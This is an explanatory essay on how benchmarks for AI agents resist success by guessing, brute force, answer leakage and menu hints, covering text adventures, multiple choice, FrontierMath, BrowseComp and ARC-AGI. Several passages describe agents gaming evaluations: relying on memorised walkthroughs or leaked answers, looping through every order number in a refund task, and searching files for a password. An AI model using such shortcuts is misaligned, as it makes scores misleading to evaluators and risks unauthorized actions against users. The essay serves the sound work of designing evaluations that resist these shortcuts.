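An *admissible action* is one that the environment accepts in its current state. Jericho's menu includes only admissible actions that also change something in the game. To find them, the software saves the game, tries a command, checks whether anything has changed, and restores the saved game. It repeats this for every template and every combination of objects in the scene. The software has therefore done most of the trial and error before the agent sees the menu.

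The menu gives away much of the puzzle because it lists only commands that change something. "Push rug" is on it, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether the rug matters. No command involves the nailed door, so the agent won't waste turns on it. When the rug moves, "open cover" appears, and an agent could notice the new option without understanding the description of the room. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that of 240 billion four-word commands, the parser can interpret perhaps 100 million, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

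Four agents played more than 30 games, and each was scored by its share of the available points. An agent that learned by practice to choose commands from a list averaged 10.7%. A similar agent that filled in command templates averaged 6.1%, and NAIL, which writes its own commands using hand-written rules, averaged 4.9%. An agent that picked at random from eleven stock commands, such as "north" and "take all", averaged 1.8%.

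The ranking fits the idea that menus help, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the template agent also used the menu during training and NAIL played each game once without any practice. The random agent's 1.8% is also less impressive than it looks. More than half of it comes from *Detective*, an easy game in which wandering around earns about 114 of 360 points, and another sixth comes from a game that starts every player with 36 points.

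### Free text and language models

A language model tends to write plausible commands instead of random ones, and *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration of how much difference this makes. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures, excluding the 28 Jericho games they used for testing. The trained model, CALM, takes the latest description, the one before it and the command in between, then generates the 30 commands to which it assigns the highest probability. A second program chooses among the 30 and learns, over a million steps of practice, which choices raise the game's score.

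In the living room, random sampling produced commands like "eat troll with egg", while CALM's list included "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug". A random pick from that list moves the rug once in 30 tries on average, compared with about once in 240,000 for a random two-word command, counting both "push rug" and "move rug" as successes.

| Agent | Source of its commands | Average score on 28 games |
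|---|---|---|
| Menu agent | Jericho's menu | 13.0% |
| KG-A2C | Its own, with the menu as a guide in training | 10.8% |
| CALM with a learner | 30 commands from GPT-2 | 9.4% |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| CALM with random picks | The same 30 commands | 1.8% |

CALM with a learner came close to the two agents that used the menu, and beat both on eight games. Yao and colleagues suggest this was partly because the menu contains commands no person would bother to type, such as throwing an egg at a sword.

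The last row shows that sensible commands weren't enough. An agent that picks at random from lists of 30 sensible commands has a 1 in 27,000 chance of choosing correctly three times in a row, so the chain still protects the game from guessing. Free text alone provides little protection once a language model has cut billions of commands to 30.

GPT-2 needed the transcripts to do this. Without them it couldn't write commands that the games understood. Current models have no such trouble.

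### Current models in text adventures

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 text-adventure tasks and gives models almost no help with them. The prompt asks for one short phrase per turn and suggests typing "help" when stuck. Jericho games make up 54 of the tasks, and the other 68 come from four sets that researchers built to train and test AI agents, with tasks such as cooking, household chores and school science experiments. Each attempt is limited to 100 commands, partly so that a random agent wouldn't eventually succeed by chance.

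The benchmark's results now include models from late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three of the four artificial sets and 93.3% on the other, but only 22.8% on the Jericho games. GPT-6 Astra has the best Jericho score at 100 commands, 24.9%. With 500 commands, its score rose to 66.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 20.0% to 57.0%.

Many of the games are too long to finish in 100 commands, so the scores at that length look worse than they are. A player following a walkthrough would have only 58.2% of the points after 100 commands and 95.8% after 500. Even so, GPT-6 Astra trailed the walkthrough by about 30 points at every length. Part of its score comes from remembering published walkthroughs, which a later section covers. For contrast, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* describes an unfamiliar game, a ten-room dungeon that its author wrote from scratch to test new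 models. Claude Opus 5, running in the author's harness, was the first to escape. One small game is weak evidence, but it shows a model completing a typed adventure that isn't a well-documented classic.

Strong models now have little trouble writing commands that a text game understands. In Cui and colleagues' analysis of the Jericho games, the parser rejected 9.7% of commands from models that answered directly and 6.9% from models that reasoned first. If Hausknecht and colleagues' estimate is right, more than 99.9% of random four-word commands would fail.

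The models stop making progress when they run out of obvious things to try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had 40 points in *Zork* by its 71st command, then spent the rest of the attempt revisiting rooms and repeating things that hadn't worked. Free-text input makes a step hardest to guess when few players would think of the right command. In *Anchorhead*, another Jericho game, the player has to arrange rubbish bins in an alley to reach a second-floor window. In *Enchanter*, the player casts spells with invented names and has to learn during the game what they do. A model is unlikely to find such commands by trying the usual ones, although it could get them from a remembered walkthrough.

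### Better clues, same interface

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate the size of the command space from the difficulty of finding the right command. It uses 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. On each turn, for up to 500 turns, the model sees the full history of the game, writes some brief reasoning and types one command. Its score is the share of labelled checkpoints it reaches on the way to finishing the game. Phan and colleagues chose this over the games' own points, which often reward exploring more than getting closer to the end.

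Each model played every game twice, once unaided and once with InvisiClues, the hint booklets Infocom published for its players. The booklets give graded, often cryptic hints rather than commands to copy.

| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
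| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

GPT-5 could type the same commands in both runs, so the number of possible commands can't explain why its score nearly doubled. The clues made the right commands easier to think of. Weaker models gained much less, which suggests that using the clues took some skill. These models are more than a year old, and the recent scores in TALES suggest that current ones would do much better.

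*TextQuests* also lets the agent return to any earlier point in the game, as people do with saved games. This makes trial and error easier, because an agent that dies or wastes an important object can go back and try something else while keeping what it has learned. Phan and colleagues saw a notable improvement when models had this option, so a high score is weaker evidence of choosing well the first time than it would be in a game without saves.

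### Where agents still get a list

Some test and training software still gives agents a list of commands or command templates. Cui and colleagues tried the prompts from four such systems on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using ten cooking games from TALES. The model scored 18% with the bare TALES prompt. The prompt from verl-agent, a framework for training agents, lists the admissible actions at every step, and the model scored 39% with it. The model scored 32% with AgentBoard's prompt, which lists templates, and 28% with each of the BALROG and IGE prompts, which list templates and also explain some of the game's rules.

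Those two prompts did worse than AgentBoard's, even though the extra rules should have helped, so differences of a few points are probably due to wording or chance. The jump from 18% to 39% is harder to explain that way. Two scores on the same games may not be comparable unless both papers report what the prompt contained.

Free text can also make a capable agent score poorly. After typing a command, several recent Claude models went on to invent the game's reply and their own next command, and later treated the invented events as real. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 478 of 1,100 responses that Cui and colleagues checked. Its average peak score was 5.3%, compared with 38.9% on the same games when it submitted each command through a tool. The tool didn't suggest any commands, so the difference came from the interface and not from easier guessing.

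### Shell commands and code

Many agents now work in a command line (a shell) or write programs, where there are far more possible commands than in any text adventure. A line of 40 characters, each one of 95 on the keyboard, has about 10^79 possible values. But the useful lines are familiar ones. In the refund task from the first section, an agent with no idea where to look might search every file for the word "password", because programmers often do that. The search would find the engineer's note in the log, even though nothing had led the agent there.

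Counting possible strings also ignores the menus that a shell provides on request. One short command lists the files in a folder, and many programs print their options if the user adds "--help". Text adventures have similar menus. AgentBoard's templates are roughly what a player would see after typing "help" in the cooking games, and they nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score.

Other agents act through tools with named fields, which work like templates. If the shop's refund tool has a single field for the order number, the agent only has to fill in that number. If a field accepts only "full" or "partial", the agent chooses from a list of two options.

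An agent that writes code can also make thousands of guesses in one action. In the refund task, a single loop that tries every order number replaces about 2,500 separate guesses. Limiting the agent's turns doesn't prevent this, so the refund tool has to limit attempts, or the grader has to fail an agent that refunds the wrong orders along the way.

Letting the agent write any program also doesn't prevent guessing if the program's output can take only a few values, as in the single-digit task from Terminal-Bench.

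### Choosing an answer or writing one

The same problem arises when the agent picks its final answer from a list. The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the correct answer even to a model that hasn't seen the question.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options reveal about the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. The last column of the table below applies the guessing correction from the first section.

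| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only | Options only, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. The extra options cut the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 10%, but the model that saw only the options did slightly better than it had on MMLU. A language model had written many of the new wrong answers, and these were apparently easy to tell from the right ones.

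An ordinary model may not use these patterns when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The table therefore shows how much a model could gain from the options, not how much they contributed to any published score.

Options can also give a model feedback. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually worked out an answer first and then looked for it in the list. If it wasn't there, they tried again or went through the options one by one. A model whose wrong answer isn't listed therefore gets a sign of its mistake that it wouldn't get on an open question.

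Their alternative to multiple choice is *answer matching*. The model writes an answer without seeing any options, and a second model compares it with the correct one. They tested both methods on difficult maths problems whose written answers a program could check. They used Scott's π to measure how closely each method agreed with the program, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors came from giving the model credit for problems it couldn't solve without the options. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matching model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

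Overall accuracy was about 50% when the model judged each option separately as true or false, and about 52% with answer matching. But the true-or-false results had an agreement score of only 0.43 with the checking program, so this format often gave credit for the wrong questions. A realistic average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a test correctly measures which problems a model can solve.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by over 20% when the answer options were removed, and the models' ranking changed. The best model tested scored 60%. Chandak and colleagues could use only questions that have a single correct answer without the options, which cut the question sets by more than half and left a higher share of science and maths questions. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once.

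Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to questions about pictures in *MMReason*. They first removed the answer options from MathVista, an existing test of mathematics with images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 40.8%, and that of a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 58.2% to 37.8%. They took this as a sign that the models had been guessing instead of reasoning.

Blind guessing can't account for all of the drop. GPT-4o would have had to guess correctly on 39% of the questions it couldn't answer without options, and a blind guess among four options is right only 25% of the time. Some of the gain from having options probably came from ruling some out or noticing a mistake when its answer wasn't listed. Some questions may also have become unclear without their options, which would explain part of the drop.

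To avoid unclear questions, Yao, Huang and colleagues chose ones with a unique answer, such as a number or a chemical compound, and dropped ones like "Which of the following statements is correct?" They rewrote 2,185 questions from existing benchmarks so that the model had to write the answer, and added 756 new ones. GPT-4o answered 30.8% of the collection correctly with the pictures and 13.4% without them. The model could no longer pick the right letter by luck, but it could still answer from memory, from the wording or by an informed guess.

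They then ran four models twice on the questions without the pictures and removed every question that any of them got right. On the remaining 1,384 questions, GPT-4o scored 25.7% with the pictures, the best of the 13 models tested, and 0.8% without them. The 0.8% was almost guaranteed to be low because GPT-4o was one of the four models used for filtering. A model that wasn't used for filtering might score higher without the pictures.

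## How large must the space of possible answers be?

Each symbol added to an answer multiplies the number of possibilities, so a designer can make blind guessing infeasible by asking for a longer answer. For example, about 9 × 10^19 numbers have 20 digits, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 2,900 years to try them all.

But with enough feedback, an agent can find one answer among 10^16 in a few hundred tries.

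### When the only reply is right or wrong

Suppose an agent has to find a password of twelve lowercase letters, and the login page shows only "right" or "wrong" after each try. There are about 9.5 × 10^16 such passwords, so the search takes nearly 5 × 10^16 tries on average. A thirteenth letter would make the search 26 times as long.

With this kind of reply, a designer can calculate how large the space has to be. If there are N equally likely answers and the agent can test k of them, its chance of success is k/N. Keeping that chance below 1 in 10,000 requires more than 10,000 × k answers:

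- If the agent submits one answer, a little over 10,000 possible answers are enough.
- If it gets a thousand tries, it takes more than ten million.
- If it can test a million candidates per second on its own computer for an hour, it takes more than 3.6 × 10^13, or a number of about 14 digits.

These figures are too low if some answers are likelier than others, as they usually are for a language model.

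### Mastermind

In the board game Mastermind, one player sets a secret code of four pegs in six colours and the other tries to work it out. With the digits 1 to 6 standing for the colours, there are 6^4 = 1,296 codes. After each guess, the first player gives a black peg for every digit in the right place and a white peg for every digit that belongs somewhere else in the code. There are 14 possible replies. (Three black pegs and one white can't occur, because the fourth digit would have nowhere else to go.)

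If the reply were only right or wrong, the search would take about 650 guesses on average. The actual reply gives more information, and a strategy that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1977 uses it to finish in at most five guesses.

Suppose the secret code is 3632 and the first guess is 1122. The reply is one black peg, for the 2 at the end. A code that produces this reply has either one 1 and no 2s, with the 1 in one of the first two places, or one 2 and no 1s, with the 2 in one of the last two places. The other three digits can each be 3, 4, 5 or 6. That leaves 2 × 4^3 + 2 × 4^3 = 256 codes, so one wrong guess rules out the other 1,040.

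| Guess | Reply | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 |
| 3632 | 4 black | Solved |

After the third guess, the remaining codes are 3632, 3662, 4562, 4625, 5532, 6425 and 6623. The fourth guess, 1462, is useful even though it can't be right, since none of the seven contains a 1. Each of the seven would produce a different reply, so any reply identifies the code. Knuth's strategy picks each guess to minimize the largest number of codes that could remain after the reply.

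If each guess can get one of r replies, g guesses can distinguish at most r^g codes. With 14 possible replies, three guesses could in principle distinguish 2,744 codes, and a space a million times larger would take only five or six more guesses. Real replies don't divide the codes that evenly, but the number of guesses needed still grows far more slowly than the number of codes.

An agent has to work out what each reply rules out, so solving Mastermind in five guesses isn't luck. But it doesn't take much insight, because a short program can list all 1,296 codes and cross out the ones that don't fit the replies.

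### A score that rises with every improvement

Now suppose the login page shows how many of the twelve letters are in the right place. The agent can start with twelve a's and change the first letter. If the score falls, the a was right. Otherwise the agent keeps trying letters until the score rises, then moves on to the next position. This takes about 150 tries on average and at most 301. As in the six-step task from the first section, the guesses add up instead of multiplying, so a thirteenth letter adds only about 13 tries on average.

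The agent can do this by keeping changes that raise the score and undoing those that lower it, without understanding anything about the password or keeping a list of the possibilities. A programming task that reports how many tests have passed can allow the same method, if small changes to the program tend to fix one test at a time.

An agent needs more guesses if the score rises only when several parts of the answer are right together. If the page gives one point for each correct block of three letters, each block has 17,576 possible combinations, and the agent needs about 35,000 tries on average. With two blocks of six letters, the average is about 309 million. The number of possible passwords is the same in all these versions.

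### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, combines a large answer space with almost no feedback. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, call the problems "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics has to be under 1%. Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts. Yang-Hui He, who helped write Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. The answer to one public sample problem has about 70 digits.

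A blind guess at a 20-digit number succeeds about once in 10^20 tries, so a limit of 1% seems very loose. It makes more sense as a limit on informed guesses. However long the answer is, a model might calculate a few small cases, notice a pattern and extend it to the full problem without knowing why it holds.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, models can test ideas by running Python code, but they submit only one answer and can't try another if it is wrong. The answer earns one point or none.

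Repeated runs give some idea of how often guesses succeed. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 problems 32 times. A single run solved 29% of them, 16 runs together solved 45%, and all 32 solved 46%. The last 16 runs added about four solved problems, but they would have added about 24 if the model had a 1% chance per run of guessing the answer to each problem left unsolved after the first 16.

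Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each, but it solved none of them. If each try had a 1% chance of success, about ten of the thousand should have succeeded, so the real chance for these problems was probably well below the limit. The test is weaker evidence about problems that models had already solved, which may include the easiest ones to guess. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor to the benchmark writes that the problems "vary greatly in guessability", and that not every author paid close attention to the requirement.

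At launch, none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In between, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so the early and late scores don't come from exactly the same test. Even so, guesses that succeed 1% of the time can't explain a score of 94%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that such benchmarks still check only the final value, so a model can get full marks with a faulty argument.

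### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The question writers started with the answer, a person, place or thing, and chose several properties that together fit nothing else (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*). One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

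The question writer only has to look up the cast of one series, while the person answering may have to search through a great many series to find the one whose cast fits the facts given. The writers also made sure that another person couldn't answer the question within ten minutes, and that neither ChatGPT nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a web research agent, could answer it.

Most systems scored below 10% on BrowseComp when it came out, and the best reached about 50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Leaked answers may account for part of the increase, since *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the benchmark's questions and answers increasingly appear online.

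### Generating and testing candidates

In both FrontierMath and BrowseComp, the grader can check an answer easily because it already has the correct one. A BrowseComp agent can also check its own answers, for example by looking up the cast of a television series, whereas a FrontierMath agent usually has to do the mathematics to tell whether a 20-digit number is right.

An agent that can check candidates can produce many possible answers and keep the ones that pass, a method called *generate and test*. Suppose there were 2,000 television series in the 1990s, and each of the three clues about the cast fits one series in ten. The agent checks all 2,000 for an actor born in Tennessee, which leaves 200. Checking those for a Caribbean immigrant leaves 20, and checking those for the clue about the father leaves two. After about 2,200 checks, the agent only has to find which of the two was short-lived.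 A person with ten minutes could check perhaps twenty series, so a question that takes a person too long may still be easy for an agent that can open thousands of pages.

A small 2025 experiment by Allabadi and colleagues showed the benefit of checking clues separately. The open-source agent Open Deep Research, which turned each question into one web search and read the top result, answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions. The researchers built a version that splits the question into constraints, searches repeatedly, and records which constraints the evidence satisfies. It answered six questions (10%), though current agents do far better.

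Generate-and-test works best when the agent can apply each clue to a list of candidates right away. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same kind, has 300 verified questions, of which 140 combine independent constraints and 160 are dependent chains. In a chain, the agent may not know what to list until it has completed the earlier steps.

Some designers can't stop the agent from checking its own answers. Epoch AI also has a collection of unsolved maths problems, which have no answer key. A program has to check each proposed solution directly, for example by testing whether whole numbers satisfy an equation, and an agent can often run the same kind of check itself. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI therefore looks for problems in which checking a solution is practical but finding one by brute force isn't. There must be far more candidates than any computer could test,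 and no partial result should show that the search is getting closer.

By autumn 2026, people and AI systems had solved ten of 49 such problems, according to He, and AI alone had solved five of those ten. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in this collection are unsolvable because the object the agent is supposed to find does not exist.

### Brute force on ARC-AGI-1

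ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so guessing the answer square by square is practically certain to fail.

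But a solver can search for the rule instead. A 2020 contest on the platform Kaggle drew 913 teams, and the winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, did this by brute force. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes how his program worked:

1. Wind wrote 42 functions that transform a grid, such as one that erases a colour. With variants, such as a separate version for each colour, there were 142.
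2. The program applied chains of up to four functions to the example grids and the new grid together.
3. It looked for chains that turned each example's first grid into its second.
4. The result of such a chain on the new grid became a proposed answer.

There are 142 + 142^2 + 142^3 + 142^4, or about 409 million, possible chains. A computer can manage that many, though it would be a lot for a person. Each function took only one grid as input, which kept the number of combinations down. The program also stored intermediate grids, so it could build on them without rerunning each chain from the start.

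The program solved 20.6% of the hidden test puzzles. It used the examples to check whether a chain could be right, and it could check as many chains as its computing time allowed without submitting anything. Having 10^100 possible grids didn't prevent this, because the program was searching a much smaller space of rules.

The runner-up also searched for chains of hand-written operations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that it had 50 operations and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful candidates and randomly changes them. Like the climb with the twelve-letter password, this depends on some wrong candidates scoring better than others.

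"I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI," Wind wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, the broad, human-like ability the benchmark was meant to help measure. Brute force could have scored even higher. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that basic program search could technically have reached 49% as early as 2020, so a method without general intelligence could have got nearly half the score.

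*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts that the best scores stayed around 34% until early 2024, even though developers had scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2020. An entry in the 2024 contest then scored 53.5% using a method that trains a model further on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

A language model can also make the search more efficient by suggesting likely rules. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) describes an approach in which the model proposes rules in ordinary language, turns them into programs, runs those on the examples and revises the ones that fail. There are far more possible programs than Wind's 409 million chains, but the model only has to try those that look plausible.

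A program that fits every example can still be wrong. If the largest shape in each example is also the only red one, "move the red shape" and "move the largest shape" both fit, but they give different answers if the largest shape in the new grid is blue. Examples that separate such rules make a lucky fit less likely, but they also help a search program throw out wrong rules.

For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute force (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). The winner of that year's contest scored 24% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Much larger models have since solved most of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on the first and 95.0% on the second. *ARC-AGI-3* replaces the fixed examples with games whose rules the agent has to discover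 by acting.

### Finding a hidden rule by experiment

When an agent chooses its own experiments, its choices affect how much it learns from each reply. The psychologist Peter Wason showed in 1960 why choosing well is difficult. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected "even numbers rising by two" and tried sets like 8-10-12. They were told yes, but the actual rule was "any rising numbers", which 8-10-12 also fits. Trying 1-2-3 would have distinguished the two rules, because it fits only the second.

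Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, turned this puzzle into a test for language models. The model has to discover a hidden property of words or concepts by proposing examples and learning whether each one fits. Models trained to reason generally did better than ordinary chat models, but none of the 12 models tested came close to the best possible performance.

In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents propose scenes and learn whether each one follows a hidden logical rule. The agents based on vision-language models chose scenes that were less informative than randomly generated ones. People did better than the agents, particularly on complex rules. Agents could also accurately label the scenes they had seen without having found the rule, so a benchmark that graded only those labels would have wrongly credited them with finding it.

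The best choice of experiment depends on what the replies contain. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) has agents design their own tests to uncover hidden numerical rules of four types. In one type, the rule checks the inputs in a fixed order, finds the first one that reaches its threshold, and returns how far it exceeds that threshold.

Suppose there are five inputs, each with ten possible thresholds, and the agent knows neither the thresholds nor the order. There are 120 orders and 100,000 sets of thresholds, so there are 12 million possible rules. If every reply is yes or no, an agent may need at least 24 experiments to identify the rule. If it sees the amount itself, nine are enough. It can find each input's threshold by setting that input high and the rest low, which takes five experiments. It then sets all five high, each by a different amount above its threshold, to see which one the rule checks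 first. It lowers that input and repeats, and after four such experiments it knows the whole order.

*Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of long visual puzzles, includes logic tasks with large numbers of possible solutions. Agents often tried every possibility on these tasks instead of ruling out whole groups at once, and their scores were low. The researchers also gave agents a hint that stated the core rule on ten tasks from across the benchmark. With this hint, the leading models completed the remaining steps in most attempts. A control hint that only described how to represent the puzzle helped much less, which suggests that finding the rule was the main difficulty.

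An agent can also do better if it writes its theory of the environment as a program. *Schema* (2026) presents an agent that writes such a program, tests it against observations, and revises it when a prediction fails. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a benchmark of games with hidden rules, and needed fewer failed attempts to discover the rules. Like Wind's program, it generates possible rules and tests them, but it can also choose what evidence to collect next.

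## How did ARC-AGI-3's designers test that luck could not win?

When an agent has to learn a game's rules by playing, a lucky run of moves can look like understanding. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 saw this in the benchmark's 2025 preview, where programs that explored mostly by trial and error completed more levels than programs built on language models. Before the full release in March 2026, the designers tested their games against random play and adopted a score that gives almost no credit for a long search.

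### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 puzzle games for the full benchmark. Each game shows the agent a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The agent takes one action at a time and sees the result, and nothing changes between its turns. It has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any one cell. Nobody tells the agent the rules or what counts as winning.

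In ls20, one of the preview games, the player moves around a map with the arrow keys, changes the shape of a symbol by touching a special object, and takes the symbol to an exit that opens only for the right shape. The second level adds objects that refill a limited supply of moves, and the third adds colour to the symbol. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the map.

The designers also tried to make general knowledge useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's technical report, the games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". An agent therefore has little to base an informed guess on. The games have codes for names because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

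ARC-AGI-3 makes guessing hard through long chains of actions and hidden rules. The agent picks from a short list of actions on every turn, so free text plays no part. The designers had to measure a random player's chance of winning because they couldn't work it out from the number of keys alone. If a level had five keys and only one winning sequence, six key presses would bring that chance below 1 in 10,000, because there are 5^6 = 15,625 sequences of that length. But a player on a map can wander off, come back and still win, so a level may have a huge number of winning sequences.

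### Random search in the 2025 preview

Entrants in a 30-day contest could practise on three of the preview's six games, and the organizers kept the other three hidden for the final test. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a *smart random agent*, which explores largely by trial and error but learns which actions have an effect and avoids repeating useless ones.

StochasticGoose, an agent from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those more often. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned where to click.

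Learning where to click can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a level has five buttons, each covering 8 × 8 cells, and the player has to click three of them in the right order. A random click has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting a given button, because the button covers 64 of the 4,096 cells. The chance of making three correct clicks in a row is 1 in 262,144. For an agent that has learned to click only on buttons, the chance is 1 in 125, even if it doesn't know what the buttons do.

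ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven entries, including these five:

| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random, neural network | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Smart random, map of screens | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random, map of screens | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Smart random, fixed rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |
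| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |

The four smart random agents completed the most levels. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level, including actions on levels it never finished. Fluxonian completed only five levels but scored higher than three of the smart random agents, because the score compares an agent's actions on each level with a person's. The contest ranked entries by levels completed, so Blind Squirrel still took second place.

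ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been "too friendly to random search".

### Exploring with a map

The third-placed agent shows how far a program can get without learning anything about a game's rules. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

1. The program divides the screen into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click on. It ignores areas that look like a status bar.
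2. It ranks the patches by how much they look like buttons, judging by size, shape and colour.
3. It records every screen it has seen and where each action led, which gives it a map of the level.
4. It tries an untested action on the current screen, starting with the most promising ones. If none are left, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has some.

The map saves so much work because many sequences of actions lead to the same screen. Suppose a level has four keys and 500 distinct screens. There are over a trillion sequences of 20 key presses, but only 500 × 4 = 2,000 combinations of a screen and a key. Even if the program needs 20 moves to reach each untested combination, it can test them all in about 40,000 moves.

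With up to 96,000 actions per game, the program solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels over five runs. (In the official contest a bug sometimes trapped it in a loop, so it completed only 12 levels of the hidden games, compared with 16 in the later runs.)

Rudakov and colleagues also compared several agents with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. On the hidden games, an agent that acted completely at random solved six levels, and Fluxonian, which used the language model GPT-4.1, solved five. A difference of one level means little, especially as Fluxonian had only one run. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old now. But if random play does as well as a language model on a benchmark, the results provide little evidence about what the model understands.

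The program solved the first level of ls20 in a median of 124 actions and the second in about 3,200, but it never solved the third. In ft09, a game about matching patterns, it took about 20,000 actions to solve the third level and never solved a later one. These levels have too many distinct screens for the program to try everything. The map also works only if the same action on the same screen always has the same result and the screen shows everything that matters.

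### A million random moves

For the full release, the designers added automatic tests that every game had to pass. In the first, a random player makes up to 50,000 moves and must not beat a level. In the second, it makes up to a million moves and must not beat any level after level one. A third test, also of a million moves, covers every level and is mainly meant to find crashes and other bugs.

The first level of each game is exempt from the limit on lucky wins because it is a tutorial. It is meant to be easy so that the player can learn the controls, and the designers accept that a random player will sometimes win it.

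A run without a win is stronger evidence that a level is hard to win by luck when the run contains more attempts. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 moves, so a run of 50,000 moves contains 500 attempts. A level that a random player wins once in 1,000 attempts would pass this test, with no wins, about 61% of the time. In a run of a million moves, or 10,000 attempts, the random player would almost certainly win at least once, and the level would fail. But a level with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a win, twice the designers' limit of 1 in 10,000, would still pass the million-move test about one time in seven.

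After n attempts without a win, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true chance of winning below 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that this chance is below 1 in 10,000 for a level, the designers would need about 30,000 attempts without a win, or three million moves at 100 moves per attempt. Random play is therefore good at finding very easy levels, but a million moves usually aren't enough to confirm that a level is under the limit.

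### Calculating the chance of a random win

In their other test, the designers build a map like Rudakov's instead of sampling. From the start of a level, a program tries every valid action in every state it reaches and records where each one leads. When two routes end in the same state, it merges them. The designers can read a game's hidden variables, such as the number of lives left, so their map can separate states that look identical to a player.

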